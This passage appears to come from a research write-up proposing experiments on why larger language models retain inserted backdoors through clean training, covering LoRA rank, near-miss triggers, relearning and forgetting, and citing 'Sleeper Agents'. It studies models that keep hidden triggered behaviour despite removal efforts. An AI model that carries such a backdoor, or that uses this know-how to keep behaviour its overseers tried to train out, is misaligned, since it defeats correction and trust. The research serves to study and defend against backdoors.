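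| Match initial strength across sizes | Larger model still keeps more | Larger model still keeps more | Larger model still keeps more | Advantage disappears | No. Zhan and colleagues varied strength within one model |
| Train only a LoRA, with equal room at each size, for insertion and removal | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains if the larger model also forgets less in general | Advantage remains | Advantage depends on the strength reached | No |
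| Add near-miss triggers with normal answers to the clean data | Little extra effect | Little extra effect | Smaller model loses more of its backdoor | No size difference at equal strength | Partly. Several studies counted false activations by size, but not their effect on survival |
| Suppress the backdoor, then retrain on a few triggered examples | Returns more readily in the larger model | Returns more readily in the larger model | Returns more readily in the larger model, still with an exact trigger | Depends on initial strength, not size | Partly. Fu and Gao tested it after weight editing, not after clean training |

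Matching initial strength should come first, because the other three explanations have nothing left to explain if the larger model's advantage disappears.

A LoRA of the same rank has more trained weights in a larger model, because its matrices grow with the model's width. The 7B Qwen model is about 2.3 times as wide as the 1.5B one. Researchers could choose ranks that make the number of trained weights equal across sizes, or vary the rank at each size. If a backdoor became harder to remove as the rank rose in a fixed base model, while its initial strength stayed the same, that would be good evidence for spare capacity.

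Direct measurements of crowding would help too. In Fu and Gao's rank-8 LoRA for the 0.5B model, the main directions for the trigger and for clean behaviour overlapped heavily, with an average squared cosine of 0.55 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125, so lack of room by itself doesn't explain the overlap. The trigger and clean behaviour may both depend on a direction that dominates the LoRA's output. If the overlap fell as the rank increased and the backdoor then survived longer, the case for spare capacity would be much stronger.

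The near-miss test needs models of several sizes that start with equally strong backdoors. The real tag still triggered the backdoor after Anthropic's adversarial training, as robust conditional computation predicts for a large model, but "Sleeper Agents" did not compare this result across model sizes.

A test of relearning after clean training would need a control model at each size that received the same clean training but never had the backdoor. Without these controls, we couldn't tell whether a large model relearned the response quickly just because it learns everything quickly. The test should also use very few triggered examples and measure the loss from the first update, because even the untouched 0.5B model learned the backdoor in two passes.

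Spare capacity and weaker forgetting predict the same result in most of these tests. To separate them, researchers could train a large model on many unrelated tasks before inserting the backdoor, then compare it with an otherwise similar model that was not trained on those tasks. If spare capacity protects the backdoor, the model trained on the extra tasks should lose it sooner. If later updates disturb large models less, the extra tasks should make little difference, and both models should also keep most of their other earlier abilities.
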